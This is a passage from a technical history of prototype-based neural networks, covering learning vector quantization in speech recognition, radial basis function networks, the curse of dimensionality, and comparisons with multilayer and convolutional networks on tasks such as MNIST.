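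At first, LVQ2 seemed far faster to train than the time-delay network. On an eight-processor minicomputer, LVQ2 learned b, d and g in about a minute, while the time-delay network had needed four days on the same machine. But Patrick Haffner and colleagues then sped up the time-delay network so much that McDermott and Katagiri stopped claiming speed as a decisive advantage. They still thought basic LVQ was faster than basic backpropagation. Training LVQ on all the consonants took two or three hours.

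All the recordings came from one male professional announcer, who read single words in a soundproof booth, and researchers had marked by hand where each sound began. The test therefore didn't measure how well either system would recognize an unfamiliar speaker's words over a telephone. The sound p was so rare that the test had only 15 examples, and LVQ got six wrong. McDermott and Katagiri also decided how long to train LVQ by checking its score on the test recordings, which probably inflated that score a little.

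A later comparison on different speech data supports the idea of a tie. Wu and Gowdy (1996), in *Shift-tolerant K-subspaces for phoneme recognition*, report 88.44 per cent accuracy for a time-delay network and 88.30 per cent for the shift-tolerant version of LVQ.

The time-delay network, one of the strongest neural speech recognizers of the day, was not clearly more accurate than a network made of prototypes. The prototype networks were more legible, but they used 4 to 13 times as many numbers as the corresponding time-delay networks. The one for all consonants held 450 prototypes, or 50,400 numbers.

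The simplest decision rule was also too weak. McDermott and Katagiri tried letting the single closest prototype, over all nine window positions, decide the answer. A person could follow that rule by looking at one pair of patterns. It recognized 95.0 per cent of the consonants, against 97.7 per cent for the rule that added up scores, so it made more than twice as many errors. Both rules used the same prototypes and nothing else changed, so the lost accuracy came from choosing the more readable rule. A person can still inspect the added scores, but explaining an answer means going through nine comparisons for each consonant.

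McDermott and Katagiri liked the simplicity of the learning rule because it needed no derivatives and was easy to divide among processors. They did not list legibility among the advantages.

### Why more dimensions favour the multilayer network

*Pattern Discrimination Using Feedforward Networks* (Rögnvaldsson, 1993) returned to overlapping clouds of random points, the kind of problem on which Kohonen's group had found that LVQ performed best. Using mathematical analysis and simulations, it found that MLPs handle many dimensions more efficiently than LVQ, mainly because of the smooth S-shaped function in each hidden unit. A lesser reason is that the MLP makes better use of its flat boundaries.

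The 1988 task shows how the S-shape helps. Suppose that LVQ has one prototype at the centre for the inner cloud and 16 around it for the outer cloud, two on each of the eight axes. The borders lie halfway between the central prototype and the others, so they form an eight-dimensional cube. If the inner cloud has a standard deviation of 1, the ideal border is a sphere with a radius of 3.85. The best cube has faces 2.5 from the centre and corners 7.1 from it. It excludes part of the inner cloud at the faces, includes part of the outer cloud at the corners, and misclassifies 12.2 per cent of points. LVQ can trim the corners only by adding prototypes, and the number it needs to approximate a sphere well grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This is one form of the "curse of dimensionality", which also affects radial basis function networks.

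An MLP can round the corners off without more units because each hidden unit's output changes gradually. If the weight vectors of nine hidden units point outward in evenly spaced directions in eight dimensions, the sum of the units' outputs can depend almost entirely on the distance from the centre, and the border where that sum reaches a given value is then nearly a sphere. Nine hidden units and one output need 91 weights, only one more than Kohonen's group allowed, so a network of about the same size could in principle have come close to the 9.0 per cent limit. However, backpropagation might well have failed to find that arrangement.

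Ten prototypes divide the input space into ten regions with flat boundaries. Ten hidden units can divide a space of ten or more dimensions into as many as 1,024 regions, because each unit's boundary runs through the whole space and crosses all the others. Hinton and colleagues made much the same argument for distributed representations in 1986.

Rögnvaldsson found that LVQ and the MLP coped equally well with small training sets, and that their learning curves fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples. The MLP's advantage was that it could express more with a network of the same size.

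LVQ did well on the speech patterns despite their 112 dimensions, probably because the patterns occupied only a small part of that space, since neighbouring slices and channels of a recording tend to rise and fall together. LVQ also used several times as many weights as its rival to reach a tie, as one would expect from Rögnvaldsson's result. Using ten times as many weights is tolerable when the network is small, but it becomes a serious handicap if that factor grows as problems get harder.

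### From single sounds to sentences

A speech recognizer has to find words in a continuous stream of sound, where the start of each consonant is not marked. Sounds also vary in length. LVQ classifies patterns of a fixed size, so it could not handle either problem by itself.

A hidden Markov model describes a speech sound as a short chain of states, with a probability for moving from each state to the next and a probability for each kind of acoustic signal a state can produce. An engineer can join the chains for separate sounds end to end to form words, and join words to form sentences. The program searches for the sequence of words that best accounts for the recording.

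Many such systems used a codebook, a list of numbered prototypes, and represented each moment of sound by the number of the nearest one. They usually made this list with k-means clustering, which places prototypes at the averages of groups of similar data. Iwamida, Katagiri and colleagues (1989), in *A Hybrid Speech Recognition System Using HMMs with an LVQ-trained Codebook*, adjusted the list with LVQ2 before using it with Markov models. On 25 Japanese sounds of varying length, with 250 prototypes, the hybrid was right 97.2 per cent of the time. The same Markov models with k-means prototypes reached at most 94.7 per cent, and LVQ without Markov models reached 95.3 per cent. The test again used one male speaker and only separate sounds, though the hybrid was intended as a step towards recognizing whole sentences. Katagiri and Lee (1990), in *A New HMM/LVQ Hybrid Algorithm for Speech Recognition*,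 pursued a similar combination at AT&T Bell Laboratories.

The Japanese hybrid also shows how LVQ2 affects prototypes. Iwamida and colleagues measured how far the test sounds for b, d and g lay from the nearest entry in each codebook.

| Codebook | Prototypes | Mean squared distance | Sounds recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 255 | 2.00 | 97.9% |
| k-means | 30 | 3.84 | 82.1% |
| The same 30 after LVQ2 | 30 | 6.73 | 98.6% |

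LVQ2 cut the errors to less than a tenth, but made the prototypes 75 per cent worse, by this measure, as likenesses of the sounds. The training rule moves prototypes to put the border in the right place, whether or not they still resemble a typical b. The 255 prototypes from k-means were nearly as accurate and would better show what the announcer's b sounded like, but the set of 30 is small enough to look through. Iwamida and colleagues concluded that faithful likenesses are a poor guide to recognition, and recommended codebooks that classify well.

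### Minimum classification error training

LVQ2 worked because it adjusted the network where it was making mistakes. In the early 1990s, researchers found that this idea could be applied without prototypes.

Juang and Katagiri (1992), in *Discriminative learning for minimum error classification*, set out a general method for reducing a classifier's errors directly. A plain count of errors is no use for gradual training, because a small adjustment usually leaves it unchanged. The method therefore replaces the count with a smooth approximation. For a classifier made of prototypes it can take this form:

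D = |x − r|² − |x − w|²

loss = 1/(1 + e^(−γD))

Here r is the nearest prototype of the right class, w is the nearest prototype of any other class, and γ sets how closely the loss approximates a count of errors. With γ = 10, the misclassified pump has a D of 0.06 and counts as 0.65 of an error. The faulty pump at (0.70, 0.30), which the original four prototypes classify correctly, has a D of −0.24 and counts as 0.08 of an error.

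Training lowers the total loss by following its slope, which gives the following rule for each example, with s for the slope of the loss at D and ε for the size of the step:

r ← r + 2εs(x − r)

w ← w − 2εs(x − w)

These are the two movements of LVQ2. The slope is steepest at D = 0, halfway between the prototypes, and decreases on both sides, so it serves the same purpose as LVQ2's window but without a sharp edge. Unlike in LVQ2, examples just on the correct side of the border also have some effect.

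But the method can also use scores that aren't distances, such as those from a hidden Markov model. Training then adjusts the model's probabilities so that the right word scores higher than its closest rival. *Minimum Classification Error Rate Methods for Speech Recognition* (Juang, Chou and Lee, 1997) contrasts this approach with the older practice of estimating how the sounds of each class are distributed and hoping that good estimates lead to few errors.

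By 1992 the LVQ researchers at ATR had moved in the same direction. McDermott and Katagiri (1992) noted that LVQ is a special case of generalized probabilistic descent, the training procedure behind minimum classification error. They extended it to whole words by adding dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses a recording to fit a stored pattern. The new method still used prototypes, but they wrote that it was "no longer a purely LVQ-like method".

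This seems to me the most telling episode in LVQ's history, because it separated what made the method accurate from what made it readable.

 Engineers could keep the training on errors and drop the prototypes, and in speech recognition most of them did.

### Generalized and matrix LVQ

Outside speech, a small group of researchers went on improving LVQ itself. Kohonen's rules had no objective, and they could misbehave. LVQ2 in particular could go on pushing prototypes around long after the borders were good, and Sato and Yamada complained that diverging prototypes made recognition worse. Their remedy in the mid-1990s, generalized LVQ, scores each example by

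μ = (d₊ − d₋)/(d₊ + d₋),

where d₊ is the distance to the nearest prototype of the right class and d₋ the distance to the nearest of any other class. The misclassified pump scores (0.40 − 0.32)/(0.40 + 0.32), or 0.11, and a correct classification gives a negative score. Training reduces the total of these scores after passing each through the logistic function. Since μ can never fall below −1, there is little to gain from driving a wrong prototype ever farther away.

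Later work gave the method better theoretical support. Nova and Estévez describe a proof by Koby Crammer and colleagues that there is a limit on how much worse an LVQ classifier can do on new data than on its training data. The limit depends on the number of prototypes, not on the number of dimensions. This is compatible with Rögnvaldsson's point that many dimensions can require a great many prototypes.

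Matrix LVQ changes the measure of distance. It learns from the labels how much each input should count, which users of the self-organizing map had to decide for themselves. It replaces the ordinary squared distance with

d(x, w) = (x − w)ᵀΛ(x − w),

where Λ is a table of weights for the inputs and for pairs of inputs. In a simpler version, only the inputs themselves have weights, and a person can read off which ones matter. A noisy temperature sensor, for instance, would end up with a weight near zero.

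The full table is more powerful and harder to read. For the pump, it could learn to compare only the difference between temperature and pressure. Three prototypes would then be enough, since one healthy prototype could cover both the low readings and the high ones. But that prototype could sit at (0.5, 0.5), a pair of readings that no pump in the data has had, without changing any answer. A reader would have to study the table along with the prototypes to understand the network, and with 112 inputs the table has 12,544 entries.

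Kernel versions of LVQ place their prototypes in a transformed space, where each is represented only as a weighted combination of training examples, so a person can no longer print out a prototype and look at it.

### What replaced LVQ in speech recognition

Speech recognition researchers moved away from LVQ in the first half of the 1990s, though no single comparison decided the matter. Wu and Gowdy still used it as a baseline in 1996, but by then the standard recognizer was a hidden Markov model with Gaussian mixtures, which describe the sounds of each state as a combination of bell-shaped distributions.

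The mixtures suited the task better. A codebook records only which prototype was nearest, while a mixture also keeps how near it was, as a probability. Markov models need probabilities to compare word sequences, and Wu and Gowdy considered it a drawback that most neural speech recognizers' outputs did not represent likelihoods. This was as much a disadvantage for time-delay networks as for LVQ. The large competitions sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, also rewarded systems that could transcribe continuous speech, where Markov models were strongest.

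The first successor to LVQ was a statistical model, a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, rather than an opaque neural network. The centre of each distribution is an average sound, and so a kind of prototype. A large recognizer had many thousands of these distributions, and engineers judged the recognizer by its word errors.

Multilayer networks returned around 2010. By 2012, research groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM had shown that deep networks could replace the mixtures and make markedly fewer errors. Later systems dropped the Markov models as well and used one large network to turn sound directly into text. By then LVQ had been out of the mainstream of speech recognition for well over a decade, so deep learning can't have displaced it.

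### Where LVQ is still in use

Nova and Estévez found 665 journal articles with LVQ in the title or abstract by November 2013, about 27 a year since the late 1980s. They called the researchers behind them "a small but active community" and reported thousands of applications in medicine, industry, and image and signal processing.

Villmann, Bohnsack and Kaden (2017), in *Can Learning Vector Quantization be an Alternative to SVM and Deep Learning?*, concede that deep networks and support vector machines often do as well as LVQ or better. They recommend LVQ where memory and computing power are scarce and its accuracy is good enough, as in smart sensors and driver-assistance systems. The designer fixes the number of prototypes in advance, so the memory and computation needed for each decision are known before training starts. A sensor with 20 prototypes of ten numbers each stores 200 numbers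 and compares 20 distances, however many examples it was trained on. A support vector machine usually keeps more examples as its training set grows.

Prototypes have also found a second home as layers inside deep networks, which learn the features that LVQ had to take as given.

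## Radial basis function networks

A radial basis function (RBF) network uses all its prototypes to compute an output, whereas LVQ uses only the nearest one. Each prototype, called a centre, belongs to a hidden unit that responds more strongly the closer the input is to that centre, and the output is a weighted sum of all the responses. LVQ can only label an input, but an RBF network can also produce a number, such as the next value in a series of measurements. It could therefore do every kind of task that an MLP could, unlike either of Kohonen's designs.

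### The equation and the two stages of training

With the usual bell-shaped (Gaussian) units, the network computes

y(x) = b + Σⱼ wⱼ hⱼ(x), where hⱼ(x) = exp(−|x − cⱼ|²/s²)

Here cⱼ is the centre of unit j, wⱼ is its output weight, s is the width and b is a constant. A unit's response is 1 when the input matches its centre, 0.37 at a distance of s and 0.02 at twice that distance.

Training usually has two stages. In the first, the program places the centres by k-means clustering. It takes k examples as starting centres, assigns every example to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The program then sets the widths by a rule of thumb. In *Algorithms for Better Representation and Faster Learning in Radial Basis Function Networks*, Saha and Keeler set each unit's width to the distance from its centre to the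 nearest other centre, multiplied by an overlap factor that they chose by experiment.

The second stage finds the output weights. Once the centres and widths are fixed, each training example gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. With 1,000 examples and 100 centres, there are 1,000 equations and 101 unknowns, one for each centre plus a bias. Usually no set of weights satisfies them all, but standard linear algebra finds the set with the smallest total squared error in a single calculation. This calculation needs no starting values and can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, as backpropagation can.

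### A pump with two centres

The pump from the first section needs only two centres. Suppose they are its healthy prototypes, (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8), with s = 0.3, and the output should be 0 at both healthy prototypes and 1 at both faulty ones. The two units' responses add up to 1.0003 at a healthy prototype and 0.0366 at a faulty one. By symmetry the units share one weight, w, so the four equations reduce to two:

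b + 1.0003w = 0

b + 0.0366w = 1

The solution is w = −1.04 and b = 1.04, so the network starts with a fault score of 1.04 and subtracts up to 1.04 for resemblance to either kind of healthy pump. For the reading (0.7, 0.3), each unit responds at 0.056 and the output is 0.92, which counts as a fault.

*Radial Basis Functions, Multi-Variable Functional Interpolation and Adaptive Networks* (Broomhead and Lowe, 1988) solved the same problem algebraically, with inputs of 0 and 1. It also showed that without the constant, the best available weights are positive, and the output is higher for the cases that should give 0 than for those that should give 1.

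The choice of width can change the answers. If s is 0.6, the solution becomes w = −2.50 and b = 2.84, which still fits the four prototypes exactly.

| Reading | Output with s = 0.3 | Output with s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy prototypes | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty prototypes | 1 | 1 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.58 | −0.19 |

If an output above 0.5 means a fault, the wider network classifies the hot pump with low pressure as healthy. The four equations give no reason to prefer one width over the other.

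Clustering would not have found these two centres. The tightest two clusters pair groups of readings that share a temperature or a pressure. Pairing by temperature puts the centres at (0.2, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.5). Each centre is then equally far from a cool pump with low pressure and a cool pump with high pressure, so the two pumps produce identical responses and no output weights can separate the healthy one from the faulty one. Four centres would solve the problem, but in general, placing centres without using the right answers requires more of them.

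### Where the design came from

Broomhead and Lowe worked at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in Malvern, England. *Radial Basis Function Networks* (Lowe, 2015) traces the idea to a talk Broomhead heard by Michael Powell, a Cambridge mathematician who studied how to pass a smooth surface exactly through scattered data points by centring one radial function on each. Broomhead and Lowe used fewer functions than data points so that the surface would not have to follow every random error. Lowe illustrates this with 20 noisy measurements of a sine wave. Three centres give almost a straight line, seven come close to the true curve, and 20 reproduce all the noise.

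Broomhead and Lowe wanted to understand learning better, and were less concerned with whether a person could read the units. They called it "an act of faith" that an MLP could model speech well enough to classify it, and hoped that an explicit method of fitting surfaces would help to explain how such networks generalize. Lowe has since said that it is incorrect to assume the units must be local and Gaussian. The 1988 paper also used a function that grows with distance from the unit's centre. Such a unit responds most to the inputs least like its centre, which makes the centre a poor prototype.

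Moody and Darken, whose main interest was speed, made the units local and introduced the two-stage training. Poggio and Girosi (1989), in *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning*, started from the problem of finding a function f that fits the examples without being needlessly rough. They looked for the f that minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ · (roughness of f),

where λ sets how much smoothness matters. For suitable measures of roughness, the best f turns out to be a sum of radial functions, one for each example. To save computation, they then replaced these with a smaller number of movable centres. Poggio and Girosi made more of the prototypes than the other inventors did. They described the centres as templates and the whole network as an extension of a look-up table, adding that "if memory is cheap, look-up tables are a good starting point".

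In 1991 Jooyoung Park and Irwin Sandberg proved that an RBF network with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. Roughly, a grid of narrow bumps of the right heights can follow any continuous surface, and a finer grid follows it more closely. Other mathematicians had already proved the same for MLPs in 1989. Both designs could therefore approximate the same functions in principle, but the proofs gave no upper limit on how many units a task might need.

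### Faster training, ten times the data

Moody and Darken tested their network by having it predict the Mackey-Glass series, an artificial chaotic signal, 85 steps ahead from four earlier values. According to Wettschereck and Dietterich, the RBF network needed ten times as much training data as an MLP to predict equally well. Moody acknowledged that backpropagation gave better predictions and attributed this to its being completely supervised, meaning that it uses the correct answers to adjust every weight. The RBF network's training used them only for the output weights.

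In return, training was much faster. Saha and Keeler wrote that RBF networks were "potentially 1000 times faster" than backpropagation at comparable error rates, and credited the figure to Moody. Moody also reported that a related design with local units trained in 3.5 minutes on a Sun workstation, compared with an estimated 4,000 to 8,000 minutes for backpropagation. The estimate was a rough conversion from time on a Cray supercomputer, and Moody warned that other comparisons could easily differ by a factor of ten or more.

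This trade-off made more sense when labelled data was easy to collect. Recording a signal like the Mackey-Glass series for longer yields more examples, and later values of the signal supply the right answers. For medical scans or hand-labelled speech, people have to do ten times the labelling to produce ten times the data.

### Centres as fuzzy rules

People can read an RBF network as a set of rules as well as a set of examples. A Gaussian of distance is a product of separate Gaussians, one for each input, so the pump network's unit at (0.2, 0.2) amounts to the rule "If the temperature is about 0.2 and the pressure is about 0.2, take 1.04 off the fault score." The rule is fuzzy, meaning that its conditions can be partly true. For the reading (0.7, 0.3), the temperature condition is true to degree 0.06 and the pressure condition to degree 0.89. The unit's response is their product, 0.056.

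Roger Jang and Chuen-Tsai Sun proved in 1993 that an RBF network and a fuzzy rule system compute the same function under five conditions:

- There is one hidden unit for each rule.
- Every rule's conclusion is a constant.
- The conditions within a rule are Gaussians of the same width.
- The rule system multiplies the degrees of truth to combine a rule's conditions.
- Both systems combine their units or rules in the same way, by a weighted sum or a weighted average.

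Fuzzy systems were popular with control engineers at the time, partly because an expert could write their rules in words. The proof meant that a program could learn such rules from data, or that an expert's rules could serve as a network's starting point.

The equivalence holds for any number of rules, but it helps a reader less as the number grows. The basic network that Wettschereck and Dietterich trained to pronounce English had 250 centres and 203 inputs, so it translates into 250 rules with 50,750 conditions in total. An expert who writes rules also tends to reuse a few terms, such as "hot" and "cold", with fixed meanings. Clustering gives each centre its own values, so the meaning of "hot" can differ slightly from rule to rule.

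Overlap between units makes the rules harder to use even when there are only two. In the pump network with s = 0.6, both rules apply strongly to the reading (0.4, 0.4). One takes 2.00 off a starting score of 2.84 and the other takes off 1.03, so a person using only the stronger rule would get the wrong total. With s = 0.3, the weaker rule takes off only 0.03, so the stronger rule alone gives nearly the right total.

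### What tuning does to the centres

Gradient descent can adjust the centres along with the output weights, as backpropagation adjusts all the weights of an MLP. Platt (1991), in *A Resource-Allocating Network for Function Interpolation*, explained that a unit's centre moves towards the input if a stronger response would reduce the error, and away if a stronger response would increase it. Like the push in LVQ2, the movement away can leave a centre where there are no data.

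Platt measured the benefit of tuning the centres on the Mackey-Glass series, with 500 training examples. A network with 100 centres chosen by k-means had an error of 0.54, and tuning them cut this to 0.20, on a scale where always guessing the average scores 1. In the pronunciation task, Wettschereck and Dietterich found that tuning raised the share of words with every letter right from 3.7 to 19.8 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent for backpropagation.

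Poggio and Girosi described the same adjustment as a search for better templates, which may be true of some problems but does not seem true of the pronunciation network. After tuning, its centres were nearly identical in the outer letters of the seven-letter window, which matter least for pronunciation. Typical stretches of English vary in their outer letters, so these centres can't have been typical examples. Training had in effect removed those letters from the comparison by making the centres alike there.

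Tuning also made the network slower to train. Wettschereck and Dietterich reported that tuning took about as long as backpropagation. An RBF network with tuned centres could compete with the MLP, but it had lost both of the advantages that had set it apart.

Platt's own network started with no units and added one whenever an example was both far from all existing centres and badly predicted, using that example as the new centre. Without tuning, it reached an error of 0.17 with 100 units, slightly better than the tuned k-means network, and every centre was a real input that a person could look up. Tuning reduced the error to 0.066 but gave up these readable centres. On this task, then, most of the improvement over plain clustering was possible with readable centres.

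### The curse of dimensionality

Hinton and colleagues' 1986 objection to local codes also applies to RBF networks. If we divide each input's range into ten cells and place a centre in every combination of cells, d inputs need 10^d centres. This is the curse of dimensionality. Verleysen's *Learning high-dimensional data* traces the phrase to the mathematician Richard Bellman.

The hidden units of an MLP scale differently because their flat boundaries (hyperplanes) cut across one another. In general position, meaning that no two are parallel and no more of them than necessary meet at a point, n hyperplanes divide a d-dimensional space into

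C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For ten hyperplanes in five dimensions this is 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 + 210 + 252 = 638, against ten regions for ten prototypes.

| Inputs | Centres needed for ten cells per input | Regions from ten prototypes | Regions from ten hyperplanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 56 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10 | 176 |
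| 5 | 100,000 | 10 | 638 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 10 | 1,024 |

In five dimensions, ten prototypes take 50 numbers to store and ten hyperplanes take 60, so the MLP's extra regions require only ten more numbers. But the answers in its 638 regions depend on one another, because they are all set by ten output weights and a constant, whereas each of the ten prototypes can have its own answer. The extra regions therefore help only when the task has a pattern that repeats across regions, in which case the MLP can give the right answer even in regions with no training examples.

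Gaussian units also stop being usefully local as the number of inputs grows. In one dimension, about 90 per cent of the volume under a Gaussian curve lies within 1.65 standard deviations of its centre. Verleysen points out that this share falls to about 1 per cent in ten dimensions. The rest lies in the tails, where each unit's response is weak and many units overlap.

Poggio and Girosi used results by the statistician Charles Stone to estimate how many examples a learner needs. To approximate a function of two variables to within an error of 0.05, the best possible method needs about 8,000 examples if the function is twice differentiable, a modest degree of smoothness. With ten variables and the same smoothness, it needs about 1.3 billion. If the ten-variable function is differentiable ten times, about 8,000 are enough.

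These limits apply to every method, including MLPs, if all we know about the function is that it is smooth. Poggio and Girosi expected them to affect most other neural networks at least as badly. A method can do better only if it makes a further, correct assumption about the function.

### Functions that vary a great deal

Yoshua Bengio, Olivier Delalleau and Nicolas Le Roux argued in 2005 that the main problem for local methods is how many times a function goes up and down, rather than how many inputs it has. They showed that if some straight line through the input space crosses the border between two classes 2k times, a classifier that adds up Gaussians of equal width needs at least k of them. If the line crosses the border 100 times, the classifier needs at least 50 Gaussians, even with only one input.

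The number of training examples needed grows as well, because a local method bases its answer for each region on the examples in or near it. If the function has a million ups and downs, the method needs examples of roughly all of them, however regular the pattern is. A person who sees a few squares of a chessboard can fill in the rest, but a method that assumes only that nearby squares are alike cannot.

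Their most striking case was parity, which depends on whether an odd or even number of on-off inputs are on. The pump problem is parity with two inputs. They proved that a network of equal-width Gaussians centred on possible inputs needs at least 2^(d−1) Gaussians for d inputs. That is two for two inputs, as in the pump network above, and 524,288 for 20 inputs. An MLP can compute parity for 20 inputs with 20 hidden units, each of which detects whether at least a certain number of inputs are on.

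The proof depends on the centres being possible inputs. If they can be anywhere, 21 Gaussians are enough for 20 inputs. The centres can then all lie on the diagonal, at points such as (0.35, 0.35, …, 0.35), because the distance from such a point depends only on how many inputs are on. But each input is either on or off, so no possible example matches these centres. In this case, then, the network needs a huge number of Gaussians only because its centres must be points that a person could recognise as examples.

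Parity is an artificial task, and backpropagation often fails to learn it from examples when there are many inputs. The result shows what each kind of network can represent compactly, not what it will learn in training. Its relevance to practical problems depends on whether real-world functions also vary a great deal while following a simple pattern.

### Data on a surface, and learned distances

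Defenders of local methods can reply that real data, like the speech patterns on which LVQ did well, often fill very little of their input space. If the data lie close to a curved surface of few dimensions, a network needs centres only on that surface, and clustering puts them there.

The Mackey-Glass task, for example, has four inputs, but the data lie close to a surface of about two dimensions. Moody's related design used a grid with 65 points along each of the four axes, or 17,850,625 in all, yet it stored only 4,096 values for that grid. This is close to the 4,225 (65²) points that a two-dimensional grid would need.

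This reply works better against the cell-counting argument than against the argument by Bengio and colleagues. Even data on a one-dimensional curve will need many centres if the correct output changes many times along the curve. Verleysen also cautions that the curse of dimensionality remains important, although it is less severe in real problems than in the worst case.

A network can also learn how much each input should count towards the distance. When Wettschereck and Dietterich kept the centres found by clustering but learned a weight for each input, the share of letters right rose from 57.7 to 62.4 per cent on the data they used to choose between designs. Tuning the centres instead gave 72.2 per cent. Learning input weights, like the simpler version of matrix LVQ, keeps both the centres and the weights readable. The weights can reduce an input's influence or remove it, but they can't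 combine several inputs into a new feature, such as "this letter is followed by a silent e". Poggio and Girosi conceded that their theory didn't help with choosing input features, which they called probably the most difficult problem in learning.

### Why depth helps with composed functions

A composed function applies one simple step after another. Such a function can vary enormously even though each step is easy to learn, and one of Broomhead and Lowe's own test problems shows how. They trained RBF networks to predict the next value of a chaotic sequence that follows the rule

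xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ)

A plot of the next value against the current value has a single smooth hump, which a few Gaussians can fit. The plot for two steps ahead has two humps, and the number doubles with each further step. The plot for ten steps ahead has 512 humps and crosses the halfway level 1,024 times. Bengio and colleagues' result implies that a single layer of equal-width Gaussians needs at least 512 units to predict whether the value will be above or below that level. A stack of ten small networks, each computing one step, needs only a few units per layer. If all ten share the same weights, the program has to learn only one hump.

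The stack has to learn that hump very accurately, because an error in this sequence doubles on average at every step and grows about a thousandfold over ten steps. But it needs far fewer examples than learning 512 separate humps would.

Poggio and Girosi noticed that repeating a simple step could replace a much more complicated function, and suggested training RBF networks this way. Yet they doubted that networks with several layers of radial units would be much use in general, because they saw no reason why the functions suited to such networks should form "a large and interesting class". The later success of deep networks with images, speech and language suggests that they were mistaken. Their theory also allowed for a hierarchy in which one network produces features for others to use, which is close to what deep networks do.

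RBF networks are harder to train and to interpret when their layers are stacked. A Gaussian unit's response is almost flat far from its centre, so an input far from every centre in a layer gives backpropagation almost no gradient. A centre in the first layer looks like an input, but a centre in the second layer is a typical pattern of first-layer responses, which a reader can interpret only after understanding all the first-layer units.

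### Where RBF networks are still in use

Broomhead and Lowe's original article gained citations slowly at first but had more than 3,000 by 2015. Lowe says the method has lasted more because of the insight it gives into learning than because of its capability.

Engineers still use RBF models for problems with few inputs where each example takes a lot of time or money to produce. A simulation of a car crash can take hours, so a designer may run it a few hundred times, fit an RBF model to the results, and search that model for promising designs before running the simulation again. Aerodynamics researchers use radial functions to shift the grid of points around a wing as the wing bends. In control engineering, fixing the centres makes the output depend linearly on the weights, so it is easier to prove that a controller will stay stable while it learns.

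In 2023 Bernhard Kerbl and colleagues introduced 3D Gaussian splatting, a close relative of radial basis function networks that has become popular in computer graphics. It reconstructs a scene from photographs as a collection of up to several million coloured Gaussians. Gradient descent adjusts their positions, shapes and colours, and the program blends them by depth instead of adding them up. Since the Gaussians sit in ordinary three-dimensional space, the curse of dimensionality hardly matters. An artist can delete a chair from the scene by selecting the Gaussians that make it up, although nobody inspects them one at a time.

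## Image recognition from handwritten digits to ImageNet

The MNIST dataset of handwritten digits gave prototype networks, multilayer perceptrons and several newer designs a common test. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, built it from two collections of the US standards agency NIST. Census Bureau employees had written the digits in one collection, and high-school students had written those in the other, which were much harder to recognize. The team mixed the two into 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels.

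### Error rates on MNIST

The table gives the percentage of test digits that each method got wrong after training on the original images.

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 12.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 5.0% |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 300 units | 4.7% |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 4.5% |
| RBF network, 1,000 centres | 3.6% |
| MLP, hidden layers of 300 and 100 units | 3.05% |
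| MLP, hidden layers of 1,000 and 150 units | 2.95% |
| Small convolutional network (LeNet-1) | 1.7% |
| Support vector machine, two versions | 1.4% and 1.1% |
| Convolutional network (LeNet-5) | 0.95% |

The RBF network beat both MLPs with one hidden layer and lost to both MLPs with two. Size explains neither result, since the RBF network stored about 795,000 numbers, as did the 1,000-unit MLP it beat, and the smaller MLP with two hidden layers beat it with only about 267,000. LeCun and colleagues tried just one RBF network and left its centres where k-means clustering had put them. Tuning the centres might have lowered its error, as it did in Wettschereck and Dietterich's pronunciation task.

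On these digits, an opaque code was not an advantage in itself. A second hidden layer helped, but knowledge about handwriting helped far more. Straightening slanted digits before training cut the error of the 300-unit MLP from 4.7 to 1.6 per cent and that of nearest neighbours from 5.0 to 2.4 per cent.

Nearest neighbours did better still with the tangent distance, which largely ignores small shifts, rotations and changes in size or line thickness. Its error of 1.1 per cent was close to LeNet-5's. The method is also about as legible as a digit recognizer can be, since it can show each new digit beside the most similar stored one. Its main drawbacks were the memory and computing time it needed. Even with the plain distance, comparing a digit with 60,000 stored images of 400 pixels takes 24 million multiplications, while LeNet-5 needed roughly 400,000. LeCun and colleagues expected this gap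 to widen as training sets grew.

"Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition" gave less weight to training time, where RBF networks had their clearest lead, than to accuracy. LeNet-5 took two to three days to train on one processor, but the paper argued that any final user would accept a long training run for even a marginal gain in accuracy.

### How convolution works

A convolutional network tests for the same small pattern everywhere in an image. Each unit in LeNet-5's first hidden layer receives input from a patch of five by five pixels. The units form six grids called feature maps, and the units in each map share 25 weights and one constant. The layer has 4,704 units but only 156 numbers to learn. If each unit had its own weight for every pixel of the 32-by-32 input, there would be 4.8 million. The time-delay network for speech had already shared weights in this way across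 successive moments of a recording.

Sharing weights helps with the shifted lines that made pixel distances so misleading for self-organizing maps. If a vertical line moves one pixel to the right, the responses in a feature map that detects vertical lines also move one place to the right and otherwise stay the same. The next layer averages these responses in two-by-two blocks, so the exact position matters less. Later layers combine simple features into larger ones. LeCun and colleagues give the example of a 7, which has the end of a roughly horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a roughly vertical stroke at the bottom. However, the network learns its features through backpropagation, and they need not be ones that a person could describe like this.

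### The prototypes at the end of LeNet-5

LeNet-5 was an ancestor of today's opaque image networks, but its output layer consisted of prototypes that anyone could read. The last hidden layer reduces an image to 84 numbers, x₁ to x₈₄. The output unit for character i then computes

yᵢ = Σⱼ (xⱼ − wᵢⱼ)²,

and the character with the smallest result wins. This is an RBF unit that reports the squared distance itself instead of a bell-shaped function of it. The designers set the weights wᵢⱼ by hand to 1 or −1, so that the 84 weights of each unit formed a tiny picture of the printed character, 7 pixels wide and 12 tall. The rest of the network had to learn to turn handwriting into something close to these pictures.

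Legibility was not among the designers' three reasons for this arrangement. One reason was to give similar characters similar codes. If the pictures of the letter O and the digit 0 differ in 4 of their 84 squares, the squared distance between their codes is only 16, because each differing square adds 4. For two characters that differ in 40 squares, it is 160. A round shape therefore scores well as both O and 0, and a program that takes spelling into account can choose between them. The designers conceded that this does little for isolated digits.

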